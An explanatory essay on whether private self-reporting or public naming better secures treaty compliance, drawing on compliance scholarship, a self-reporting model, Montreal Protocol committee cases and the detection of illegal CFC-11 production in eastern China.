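# Confidential self-reporting and public naming of states that break treaties

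## The two claims and how to test them

When parties to a treaty suspect that a state has broken it, they have two basic ways to respond. They can ask the state in private what happened and invite it to self-report, which means stating that it has broken, or may break, an obligation. Or they can publicly name the state and the rule it has broken. A compliance committee often makes this choice. This is a treaty body that examines a party's difficulties and recommends help, warnings or penalties. Governments have faced the choice over the ozone layer, whaling, human rights and several kinds of weapons. Parties to a treaty limiting AI would face it too, but an admission might also reveal a state's AI capabilities to a rival.

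One claim is that private dialogue brings candid admissions, because most states that fall short of a treaty did not mean to and would welcome help. The competing claim is that only exposure changes behaviour, because a state that profits from a breach will deny it for as long as it can. Both draw on a 1990s dispute between scholars over a slightly different question, why states comply with treaties at all.

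### The managerial school and its critics

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is a standard statement of the view that most breaches call for dialogue and help. It argues that governments rarely set out to violate a treaty, and that most apparent breaches result from ambiguous language, lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take.

Two governments can read the same ambiguous clause differently in good faith. The Reagan administration, for example, set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each planned test of a space-based missile defence against the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited such systems. The unit concluded that the tests complied, usually because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. It kept its rules secret, and no Soviet lawyer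 had approved them. Chayes and Chayes thought the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests defended in the same way.

Lack of capacity matters most when a treaty targets private conduct, such as factory emissions, because the government must build a regulatory system before anything changes. It can even prevent a state from filing a declaration, the routine data that every party must submit whether or not the data show a breach. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the parties had fully reported their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical assistance. Compliance can also take time. The START agreement on strategic nuclear weapons gave its parties seven years to make their reductions,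 so an assessment after two years would have been misleading.

If these are the usual causes, punishment mostly won't help, because it doesn't give a ministry the chemists it lacks, for example. The managerial school prefers clearer rules, better ways of settling disputes, money and technical help, and more transparency. Much current treaty practice follows this approach. *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* (Foster and Voigt, 2024) describes non-compliance mechanisms in trade, finance, disarmament, human rights and environmental law. The procedures are non-adversarial, and most carry no punitive sanctions.

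None of this is an argument for secrecy. A non-adversarial hearing can take place in front of the press, and Chayes and Chayes valued discussion among the parties "often in the hearing of a wider public audience" as a way of settling what the rules mean. The claim that privacy brings candour extends their diagnosis. A state that failed to comply because it lacked the capacity has little to hide from someone who offers help, and more to lose from publicity. This is plausible but needs its own evidence.

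The enforcement school holds that demanding treaties survive only if others detect breaches and penalize them. Its best-known statement, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), accepts that compliance is generally good but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. The paper gives the example of a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras play equally well, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals chose easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they may sign mainly those that require little of them.

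To control for this, Downs and colleagues proposed looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated the link between depth and punishment with a model of two states that each start with a tariff of 100 percent. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of keeping the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment, while even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. They relied on the general result that deeper cuts need longer punishment, not on the exact figures, which depend on the payoffs and discount rate they assumed.

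They also had cases that fit none of the three managerial causes well. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships by tonnage, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000. A tonnage limit is clear, and navies able to build such ships were also able to measure their tonnage.

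Downs (1998) reports in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that he and two colleagues scored fifty multilateral environmental agreements for depth and strength of enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement, and five were too vague to classify. Depth and enforcement correlated at 0.74. Downs called the depth measure crude. It also recorded how much behaviour had changed since signature, so the correlation cannot show whether penalties produced the change or whether governments already intending to change were more willing to include penalties.

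His doubts about the three causes bear more directly on private dialogue. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague on purpose, and a government can later use the vagueness as an excuse. Capacity is also partly a choice, since governments decide what to spend on carrying out a treaty. So a state that admits a shortfall and blames a lack of money may be reporting the shortfall truthfully but misstating the reason for it.

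The enforcement school does not quite make the case for publicity, either. Downs had in mind penalties such as withholding a loan, excluding the state from some other agreement, and retaliating in kind, and a government could impose any of these without publicizing the breach. Public naming helps to enforce a treaty when it adds to the penalty for a breach or brings in others who can add to it. Downs did not need the much stronger claim that *only* exposure works.

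### Four questions about disclosure

Arguments about "private" and "public" procedures tend to run together four questions: who speaks, who hears, when, and in how much detail.

The state itself, a rival or a neutral body may report a breach. The state has reason to understate it and a rival to exaggerate it, while a neutral body may lack access to the site. A neutral body's reasoned finding of who carried out a prohibited act is called an attribution. The party that reports a breach may not be the one that discovered it. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, treats detecting a breach and bringing it to light as separate tasks, and argues that who performs them depends on whether the victims can easily notice the breach and whether their own state shares their interest. Human rights abuses meet only the first condition, because the victims know what happened to them but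 the state that ought to speak for them committed the abuse.

The audience can be a single official in a treaty secretariat, a committee, all the parties, or the general public. A statement to all the parties reaches every rival even if no newspaper prints it. The size of the audience also matters apart from any effect on candour. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that publicity about breaches can persuade other states that the rule is already failing. Shaming, which aims to change a state's conduct by naming and condemning it publicly, needs a wide audience by definition.

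How much an admission reveals depends on its timing and detail. A state may warn that it is about to miss a deadline, confess soon after a breach, or concede a breach that satellites have already photographed. Only the first two provide new information. The admission may state only that a breach occurred, or also give its size, location and method. These details are seldom sensitive for a refrigerant factory, but for a weapons laboratory they may be exactly what the state is protecting.

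Many procedures provide mixed evidence. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory. As Chayes and Chayes recount, the American and Soviet governments argued over it for years, sometimes at the highest level. American presidents also listed it among alleged violations in their reports to Congress, and the United States tied progress on later agreements to a settlement. The Soviet Union maintained that the radar tracked objects in space, then acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Because the United States used private talks, public accusation and a material penalty, we cannot tell from the outcome alone which of them moved the Soviet leadership.

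A procedure can also combine confidential reporting and public naming by design. In staged disclosure, a case begins in private and becomes public if the state does not correct the breach.

### When a state will confess

Economists who study law enforcement have worked out when an offender gains by owning up. Let R be the cost to a state of confessing, p the detection probability (the chance that others discover a breach the state has not reported), and D the cost to the state if they do. A state that weighs only these costs will confess when

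R < p × D.

The condition comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). Kaplow and Shavell were thinking of firms that report pollution and drivers who report accidents. In their model, an offender who reports receives a fixed sanction, while one who keeps quiet may be examined and is sanctioned if caught. For states, R must include embarrassment, whatever the state gives up by ending the breach, and whatever the admission reveals, as well as any fine.

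Suppose that a state loses 2 units by confessing in private (R = 2) and would lose 10 if its breach were discovered. It confesses if p, the chance of discovery, is above 0.2. If the treaty body publishes every confession and publicity raises R to 6, the state confesses only if p is above 0.6. A government that puts p at 0.4 would therefore confess to a closed committee but not to an open one. This is the managerial claim about candour in its simplest form. It applies only when p is between 0.2 and 0.6, because a state stays silent under either procedure when p is lower and confesses under either when p is higher.

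Promised aid also lowers R. If a confessing state can expect technical help worth 1.5, its private R falls from 2 to 0.5, and it confesses whenever p exceeds 0.05. Help worth more than 2 makes confession the better choice even with no risk of discovery. Downs warned of moral hazard, since states that see others receive resources for falling short may take compliance less seriously.

Light sanctions for confession weaken deterrence even without aid. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person commits the harmful act if the benefit is at least as large as the smaller of R, the sanction for a confessed offence, and p × D, the expected sanction for a concealed one. With p at 0.5 and D at 10, a state that could not confess would commit a breach only if it gained at least 5. If R is 2, a state that can confess would also commit breaches worth between 2 and 5. The model's solution is to set R equal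 to p × D. Offenders then report, deterrence is unchanged, and the authority saves the cost of examining people who have already come forward.

The effect of leniency towards states that confess to violations depends on the older dispute about why states break treaties. Leniency does little harm if a state was unable to comply, because there was no decision to deter, but it encourages more violations if the state broke the treaty for gain.

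Publicity can also encourage candour. Suppose a treaty body hears confessions in private but publicly names every state it catches concealing a breach, and this doubles D to 20. With R still at 2, the threshold falls to 0.1. The effect of publicity on candour therefore depends a good deal on which states the body names.

These numbers are only illustrations, and the model fits states imperfectly. Kaplow and Shavell assumed an authority that sets and enforces sanctions. No treaty body can promise that a state caught in concealment will bear D, and governments can only guess at p. A state is also made up of many people, and an official who knows of a breach may be hiding it from his own minister. In that case, no offer to the government will get it reported.

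### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that private dialogue works would be a case in which a state confidentially told a committee about a breach nobody else had found, and the admission was later proved complete. An admission made after a satellite photograph reveals the breach is much weaker support, because detection was by then almost certain and even a damaging confession could seem likely to do the state less harm than continued denial. A treaty that received fewer admissions after opening its proceedings to the public, with its monitoring unchanged, would also be evidence for private dialogue.

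The best test of exposure is a state that had a clear rule and ample capacity to comply, denied the breach through a long private exchange, and stopped once someone published it. Other conditions must again stay the same, which they did not in the case of oil pollution from tankers. Before 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school counted this as a success for transparency, while Downs and colleagues pointed to the detentions. Detection and penalties rose together, so the case cannot show which explanation is right.

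Simple comparisons of private with public cases also mislead. States may settle their least serious disputes quietly, as Downs noted, which would make private methods look better than they are. Private methods can also look worse than they are, because researchers may never learn of breaches that states confessed and corrected in confidence, while failed private approaches often end in public quarrels.

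Counting admissions does not solve these problems. Twenty self-reports could represent twenty-five breaches or two hundred. If the number of reports doubles the next year, states may have become more candid or may have broken the treaty more often. A treaty body can tell when a state misses the due date for a declaration, but its records don't show when a state has failed to confess a breach. Records of punishment are no better, since penalties will be rare both where they are irrelevant and where the threat of them works. Chayes and Chayes conceded that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with treaties, and they treated the tendency to comply as a working assumption.

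A test needs a record made independently of the state's own account, such as air samples, an inspection, or an archive that opens after a change of government. In the case of the naval treaty, Robert Kaufman, whose history Downs and colleagues used, argued that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, so an American count made at the time would have shown far fewer than the later history does. With an independent record, a researcher can compare what a state did with what it said, to whom, and when, though the comparison will still omit breaches that nobody has found.

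## The Montreal Protocol: states that report their own breaches

Since 1995, states have used a formal procedure under the Montreal Protocol to report their own breaches. The parties adopted an interim version of this non-compliance procedure in 1990 and a fuller one in 1992. A state that reports itself speaks to a small committee in private, but the committee then publishes a report that names the state and says how far it exceeded its limit. We can therefore learn a good deal from the Protocol's record about why states admit breaches, but less about whether privacy is the reason.

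### How a case begins and how it can end

The Protocol's Implementation Committee, which reviews compliance, has ten members, each representing a government. It sends recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which makes the decisions. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes three ways to bring a case. One party can make a submission about another. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, can raise a possible breach it has noticed, usually after writing to the state and allowing three months for an answer. Under paragraph 4 of the procedure, a state can also make a submission about itself when it finds it cannot comply.

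The parties have an "indicative list" of possible responses to non-compliance, in three grades. Grade A is assistance, including money and technical help. Grade B is a caution. Grade C is the suspension of specific rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in a controlled chemical. The parties often offer help under A and, in the same decision, warn under B that they will consider C if the state does not return to compliance. In 1996 Victor thought that the list had not affected any state's behaviour and never would. The parties first used grade C in 2025.

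The committee keeps outsiders out of its discussions. In June 1995 it refused an environmental group's request to attend, partly because an outsider's presence might limit frank discussion. But it has published a report of every meeting since its second, in all the UN languages. Confidentiality covers commercial documents, not the existence of a breach.

Even with that protection, states don't always provide the documents. Somalia had to supply evidence to revise its past consumption figures. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), Somalia cited commercial confidentiality and security clearances, since its intelligence agency keeps the records of imported chemicals. The Secretariat had already explained how the committee protects confidential data, but the Somali officials responsible for the treaty still could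 not get some of the documents from their own government.

### How often states refer themselves

No one made a formal submission in the procedure's first five years. The first came in 1995, when five states reported themselves. Victor found that even informal questions about a state's compliance with limits on chemicals, as opposed to missing data, had reached the committee because that state had raised them. The Secretariat was very reluctant to start a formal case.

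Thirty years later, the Secretariat does much more of the work of finding breaches. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) covers five new cases of consumption above the limit. The committee recorded only Israel's as a self-submission under paragraph 4. The other four, involving Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia, arose from letters in which the Secretariat asked about figures those states had filed. No party accused another in either 1995 or 2025.

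All five cases in 1995 were self-reports, compared with one of the five in 2025. These two samples are too small to establish a long-run rate. The contrast also depends on what counts as a self-report. All five states in 2025 had supplied the figures that revealed the excess, but only Israel acknowledged the problem when it filed. The other four explained their figures after the Secretariat asked.

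The share of self-referrals also depends on who else can start a case, which makes treaties hard to compare. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a state can refer itself to the compliance committee, and the committee takes up certain failures, such as a missing climate pledge or report, but one government cannot refer another. A state does not break the agreement merely by missing its own emissions target, so it has less to admit than a state that exceeds a Montreal limit. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, expert teams reviewed national emissions data and raised the questions that led to penalties. Members of the public bring most cases under the Aarhus Convention, which covers access to environmental information and justice. Few self-referrals under any of these treaties could mean that states are hiding breaches, that they have few to report, or that someone else usually starts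 the case first.

### Russia and its neighbours in 1995

In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine announced that they would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending almost all consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and two other chemicals. Led by Russia, they intended to ask the Meeting of the Parties for a special five-year grace period, but the request went to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as a set of self-reports under paragraph 4.

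The committee divided the joint request into separate cases. It left Poland and Bulgaria for later because they might still comply in 1996. It told Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to draw up plans for returning to compliance, found all three plans inadequate, and asked for more technical detail and a clearer political commitment. The committee required each state to return to the existing limits, with regular reviews, rather than tailoring the treaty to their circumstances.

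Aid gave the committee influence over the five states. None counted as a developing country, so they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to comply. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the treaty, was willing to pay, but it wanted the committee and the Meeting of the Parties to approve the plans of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine first. The parties then decided to make payments to the three conditional on their settling any problems with the committee. For this reason, Victor did not regard any of the submissions as entirely voluntary.

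The committee also proposed banning some of the three states' exports of ozone-depleting chemicals. Belarus and Ukraine, which produced none, agreed. Russia produced them and planned to keep selling them to developing countries. The Protocol allowed such sales to meet those countries' basic domestic needs. The parties eventually adopted ambiguous wording that stopped other former Soviet states from re-exporting Russian chemicals but did not explicitly ban direct Russian sales to developing countries. They recorded the decision as a consensus with only Russia dissenting.

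The committee had repeatedly asked Russia for its baseline data, the past figures used to measure reductions under the treaty, and had not received even estimates. Russia quickly supplied the full data once the committee made them a condition for approving the plan. It stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, after donor governments had paid through the World Bank to close the plants. The phase-out took about the five years Russia had first requested, though under supervision and with conditions attached to the aid.

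The five states had given a warning before the deadline, which is more informative than an admission after detection. It is less clear how candid Russia was about its conduct at the time. Some observers maintained that it was already breaking the ban on halons, chemicals used in fire-fighting, and supplying an illegal trade. Russia's own data showed compliance. Many observers privately doubted the data, but no one could check them independently. Russia could hope to receive money and time for the future failure it had reported, but could expect neither for admitting to smuggling.

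The committee also avoided the subject of unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund. Governments owed $119 million, half of it due from Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Victor suggests that scrutiny of these debts might have deterred these states from volunteering to discuss their other problems.

### Israel's wartime excess

Israel filed its data for 2024 on 30 September 2025, the last day allowed. It had consumed 4.33 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, against a limit of 1.60 tonnes. Industry adopted these refrigerants to replace CFCs, and the treaty is now phasing them out too. Israel acknowledged the excess when it filed. It explained that its defence and health services had needed the chemicals during the war and had no feasible alternative.

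Israel reported its breach even though it resulted from a deliberate decision. In November 2023 the government suspended its import restrictions by emergency order for critical security, defence and medical uses. None of the managerial school's usual causes quite fits, because the limit was clear and Israel had a working system for restricting imports.

Israel cannot have reported its breach for the sake of aid. It does not count as a developing country under the treaty, and it is paying for new cooling systems in government hospitals through a national programme. The deadline is a better explanation. Israel owed the Secretariat a declaration, and accurate figures would reveal the excess whether or not it said anything more. In the terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model, the probability of detection is close to 1 once a state has decided to file honest data. An explanation then carries little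 risk and may make the breach look less like defiance. The case does not show what Israel would have done if no figures had been due.

The correction was also easy to promise because the year it covered had already ended. On 30 March 2026 Israel submitted a plan to keep its 2025 consumption within the treaty limit. It reported consumption of 0.47 tonnes for that year, although the emergency order had remained in force until 28 October. The admission revealed little of military value, since the published account links the excess to old cooling systems in the defence sector but does not give their number or location.

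Israel may have gained some time by reporting its own breach. In November 2025 the parties declared Saint Vincent, Tajikistan and Zambia to be in non-compliance, while the committee only asked Israel for a plan and invited it to the next meeting. But all three had filed their figures months before Israel did, so Israel's late filing could explain the difference just as well as its candour.

In July 2026 the committee drafted a decision for the next Meeting of the Parties. The draft expressed appreciation for Israel's explanation and plan, and cautioned that the parties would consider grade C if Israel failed to return to compliance. It also included the standard line about continued international assistance, which has little practical meaning for Israel. The parties met in Kigali from 2 to 6 November 2026. Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) covers the meeting's discussion of the Multilateral Fund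 and the tenth anniversary of an amendment, but not whether the parties adopted the draft. In the years that Victor studied, the parties usually followed the committee, and the main exception was the dispute over Russian exports.

### North Korea and the first suspension

North Korea also supplied the evidence of its own breaches. After exceeding its HCFC limits in 2019, it submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023. It exceeded its limits again in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and the Ozone Secretariat gives the following figures for those years in ozone-weighted tonnes. The limits for 2021 and 2023 come from North Korea's plan, and those for 2024 come from the treaty.

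| Year | Production reported | Production allowed | Consumption reported | Consumption allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

The excess in 2021 was less than a tenth of one percent, and North Korean officials later called it a calculation error. The plan required production to stop in 2023, but it hardly changed that year. North Korea reported these figures but did not answer most of the committee's requests for an explanation or a new plan. The parties cautioned it under grade B in 2020, 2023 and 2024.

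A North Korean representative attended a committee meeting in 2025 and blamed the complete lack of technology transfer and financial help. North Korea had already said when it submitted its plan in 2020 that carrying it out would depend on aid. Projects to help it phase out HCFCs had stopped because of UN Security Council sanctions.

In November 2025 the parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and other parties, the first time they had used grade C. North Korea called this "wholly unacceptable" in a diplomatic note the following month. The Ozone Secretariat noted that North Korea had not reported its 2025 data by July 2026. The data were not yet late, since the deadline was the end of September, and only 113 parties had reported by mid-July. It was more telling that the Secretariat had made several attempts to reach the government before it met a member of staff from North Korea's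 mission to Thailand, who said that the country could not return to compliance because sanctions prevented it from receiving aid.

The committee had no precedent for this. Less than nine months after losing patience with North Korea's silence, it tried again to make contact, asking the country to set up a stable channel of communication. It also asked the Secretariat to examine how the sanctions would affect a new plan and whether an online workshop was feasible. If the government still didn't reply, the Secretariat was to look for a third party that could help reach it.

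Lack of capacity is a plausible reason for the breach, but perhaps not a complete one. The UN Environment Programme could offer information and a place at regional meetings despite the sanctions, and North Korea had not asked for either. The suspension was also unlikely to exert much pressure, because North Korea makes its own HCFCs and the trade that the parties banned had already shrunk to very little. No party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, and only a few had reported small imports from it in 2025.

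The suspension ends when North Korea's own data show that it is back in compliance, unless the parties decide otherwise. Apparently honest figures led to the penalty, and the government could end it by reporting lower ones. It may not falsify them, but nothing in the published record suggests that anyone could easily tell if it did.

### Aid, deadlines and publicity

Aid encourages states to admit breaches when they can receive it and expect to lose it by staying silent. Russia produced its baseline data under those conditions, as did Mauritania, which had long failed to report. In the mid-1990s the committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled Mauritania to money from the Multilateral Fund, and Mauritania submitted its data within days. North Korea lacked this incentive because sanctions would have blocked the aid however frank it was.

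The fund may shrink. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed in Kigali to provide $695 million for 2027–2029. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives $965 million for the previous three years. The figures have the same digits in a different order, so one may be a misprint. If the cut is real, developing countries will have less to gain from bringing their problems to the committee.

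The duty to submit data also matters, because a government that is over its limit must file a figure that reveals the breach, file a false one, or file nothing and commit a separate breach that everyone can see. The duty took time to become effective. In 1995 about half the parties had not yet reported their 1993 data. By 31 October 2025, 194 of 198 had reported for 2024, and the parties declared the other four to be in non-compliance for the missing data alone. Israel's admission makes most sense in light of this duty. Russia's warning came before any deadline had passed, so aid explains it better.

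The effect of publicity is harder to isolate, because the committee names states however their cases reach it. A state that reports its own breach cannot choose to do so confidentially. Being named does not make every state respond. San Marino was due to report by July 2021 on its system for licensing imports and exports of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a newer group of refrigerants. The committee's reports have named it repeatedly, but five years later it was still ignoring the Secretariat's messages.

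Pressure from the other parties probably led Saint Vincent to shorten its plan for returning to compliance, but it cannot have caused the import restrictions under which the country's HFC consumption fell. Saint Vincent reported consumption in 2024 of 45,975 tonnes, measured by warming effect, against a limit of 25,280. It blamed rebuilding after a volcanic eruption and the pandemic, and proposed to return to compliance in 2034. The parties publicly declared it in non-compliance and rejected the timetable as too long, and it came back with a plan for 2027. It had imposed the import restrictions in January 2025, ten months before the parties' decision, and its consumption fell to 17,599 tonnes that year. Saint Vincent then found the restrictions too tight to meet demand for servicing equipment and raised its import quota for 2026.

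All these cases rest on figures that the states supplied, and states sometimes revise them. Zambia first blamed its excess HFC consumption in 2024 on a typing error. Later it said that it had counted refrigerants twice, once as mixtures and once as ingredients, and it checked the new figures against customs and statistical records. The corrected data showed no breach. Kuwait also blamed a typing error in 1995, when under its original figures it would have lost the favourable terms for developing countries. Such mistakes do happen, especially with mixtures of gases, but the committee now asks for invoices or customs papers before it lets a state change its baseline. In 2026 Mali offered only signed declarations from importers, and the committee asked for more evidence.

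Documents of this kind can expose a careless declaration, but are much less likely to expose production that a government has concealed or does not know about. KT Press reports concern at the Kigali meeting that declared emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, did not match estimates from air measurements. Air measurements, rather than any state's admission, also revealed the emissions of CFC-11 from China.

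## CFC-11: a breach found by outside measurement

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow insulating foam. The states that made it had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol required production to end worldwide by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists concluded that someone was making it again, which no state had reported.

### From a slow decline to new production

Natural processes remove about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). If nobody released any more, the concentration would fall at roughly that rate. The scientists therefore inferred from a slower fall that new emissions were replacing part of the loss.

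Scientists expected some emissions, because old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11. But the amount left in this equipment shrinks every year, so the leaks should shrink too and the concentration in the air should fall faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had slowed. At remote measuring sites, the concentration fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

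They converted these rates into emissions with a simple model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes and tracks what enters and leaves each one. Emissions averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000, or 25 ± 13 percent.

The concentration of CFC-11 near the ground could also have fallen more slowly without new emissions if less of the gas had reached the stratosphere, where most of it is destroyed. Two other observations count against this as the whole explanation. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 percent, as it would if a northern source had grown. When Montzka and colleagues simulated the actual weather with constant emissions, the difference did not grow. After 2012, CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with industrial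 gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. Weather still contributed to the slowdown, and the more detailed simulations suggested that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half the estimate.

Old stocks were an unlikely source. Demolishing buildings releases CFC-11 from their insulation, but these releases should have come first in the rich countries that used most of the chemical in the 1970s, and US emissions had declined. Old stocks could explain the figures only if their leak rate had doubled in fifteen years. Accidental production in other chemical processes seemed too small to explain them. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the source was probably unreported new production.

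### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

Remote sites can show that emissions have risen, but are too far away to identify the country. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations much closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Readings there spiked when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. The scientists explain in Dialogue Earth that they then used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, and compared the simulations with the measured concentrations to work out where the gas had come from.

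Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that this is 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their regions. Nobody has located the rest, which could have come from other parts of China or from countries that no station covers well.

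The stations also measured emissions, which don't directly show how much CFC-11 was produced because most of it stays in the foam for years after a factory uses it. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, could only estimate that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year in 2013–2018. A plume of CFC-11 also doesn't show whether the factory that released it made the chemical or bought it. Eastern China was also emitting more carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 than expected, which was separate evidence of production in the region because both can escape when a factory makes CFC-11.

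### Who named China

The 2018 study named only eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, then looked for the users of CFC-11. According to Caixin Global (2019), it contacted 25 Chinese foam manufacturers and suppliers through online business platforms. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. Traders told EIA that the chemical was cheaper and made better foam.

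EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) argued that using CFC-11 was common across the industry and could explain most of the extra emissions. Eighteen admissions are good evidence that firms were using CFC-11, but weaker evidence of how widespread the practice was. Laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated. Climate Home News reported EIA's estimate that up to 70 percent of China's rigid foam production used CFC-11, but EIA had extrapolated that figure from a small group of firms.

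The Chinese government had some private notice. An EIA campaigner told Caixin Global that by June 2018 the group had a list of a few companies producing CFC-11 and gave it to the government first. That month, The New York Times' *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China* publicly identified Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong, as a source. On 25 June, UN Environment (2018) announced that the two investigations pointed to eight factories in China, while stressing its "close collaboration with China". EIA published its full report on 9 July, two days before a treaty meeting in Vienna. China had at most a few weeks between receiving the list and the accusations appearing in print, and the scientific study was already public.

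The treaty bodies were more reticent about naming a country. After the parties' meeting in November 2018, an expert task force studied "unexpected emissions" of CFC-11, a phrase that names no state. The Protocol limits a country's total production, so illegal factories can put a state in breach even if its government does not know about them. Yet it is unclear whether the parties or the Implementation Committee ever formally found China in breach. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) criticizes the treaty's monitoring and enforcement but does not mention such a finding. The committee's July 2026 agenda has no CFC-11 case either, though it would not include one that had closed years earlier.

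If there was no finding against China, it was treated very differently from Saint Vincent, which the parties declared in non-compliance for an excess equivalent to about 20,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. CFC-11 warms the climate about 5,000 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, so eastern China's extra 7,000 tonnes a year were equivalent to some 35 million tonnes. But Saint Vincent's own figures showed its excess, and the committee's procedure is poorly suited to a breach that only atmospheric measurements reveal.

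### China's response and the fall in emissions

The Chinese embassy in London described the first inspections in a letter to the Guardian, which EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* recounts. Inspectors visited 19 foam companies, found CFC-11 at one and none at twelve, and were still investigating the other six. They also found two illegal producers, confiscated their chemicals and referred both producers to the police. Scientific American's *Mystery Solved* reports that China later investigated more than 1,000 companies. In 2019 the environment ministry rejected the evidence from the Korean and Japanese stations but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

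The inspections found far less production than the atmospheric data implied. One possible reason is that factory staff knew the inspectors were coming. Staff at an insulation factory in Hebei told EIA that they had received tips about central government inspections and hid their materials. But the Chinese government was at least partly aware of the problem. According to a 2019 article in The Conversation, the authorities had closed some illegal plants over the previous several years.

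Global emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or 26 ± 9 percent, between 2018 and 2019, according to a 2021 paper by Montzka and colleagues. The 2019 total of 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes was close to the average for 2008–2012. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 concentrations no longer rose and fell with those of the other industrial gases. Eastern China's emissions fell to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, which was 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 level. These changes came before the economic slowdown of the pandemic. Nobody knows exactly how much the old foam should have been leaking by then, so some illegal production may have continued.

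### Whether exposure caused the fall

Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with leading China to crack down. This is plausible, because the Chinese authorities inspected the foam companies after EIA's report. Global emissions also appear to have started falling around mid-2018, though shifts in air circulation make the date uncertain. Montzka and colleagues attribute the decline to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017. Exposure may have prompted that enforcement, but the timing doesn't rule out other causes.

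Production may have started to fall before anyone exposed it. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 dropped one to two years before its emissions of CFC-11, which suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018. The study that made the problem public appeared in May 2018. When the New York Times visited Xingfu, Chinese regulators entered one factory minutes after the reporters had finished an interview there, according to *The New York Times May Have Solved the Biggest Environmental Mystery*. The regulators might have been responding to EIA's list or the published study, or continuing a campaign of their own.

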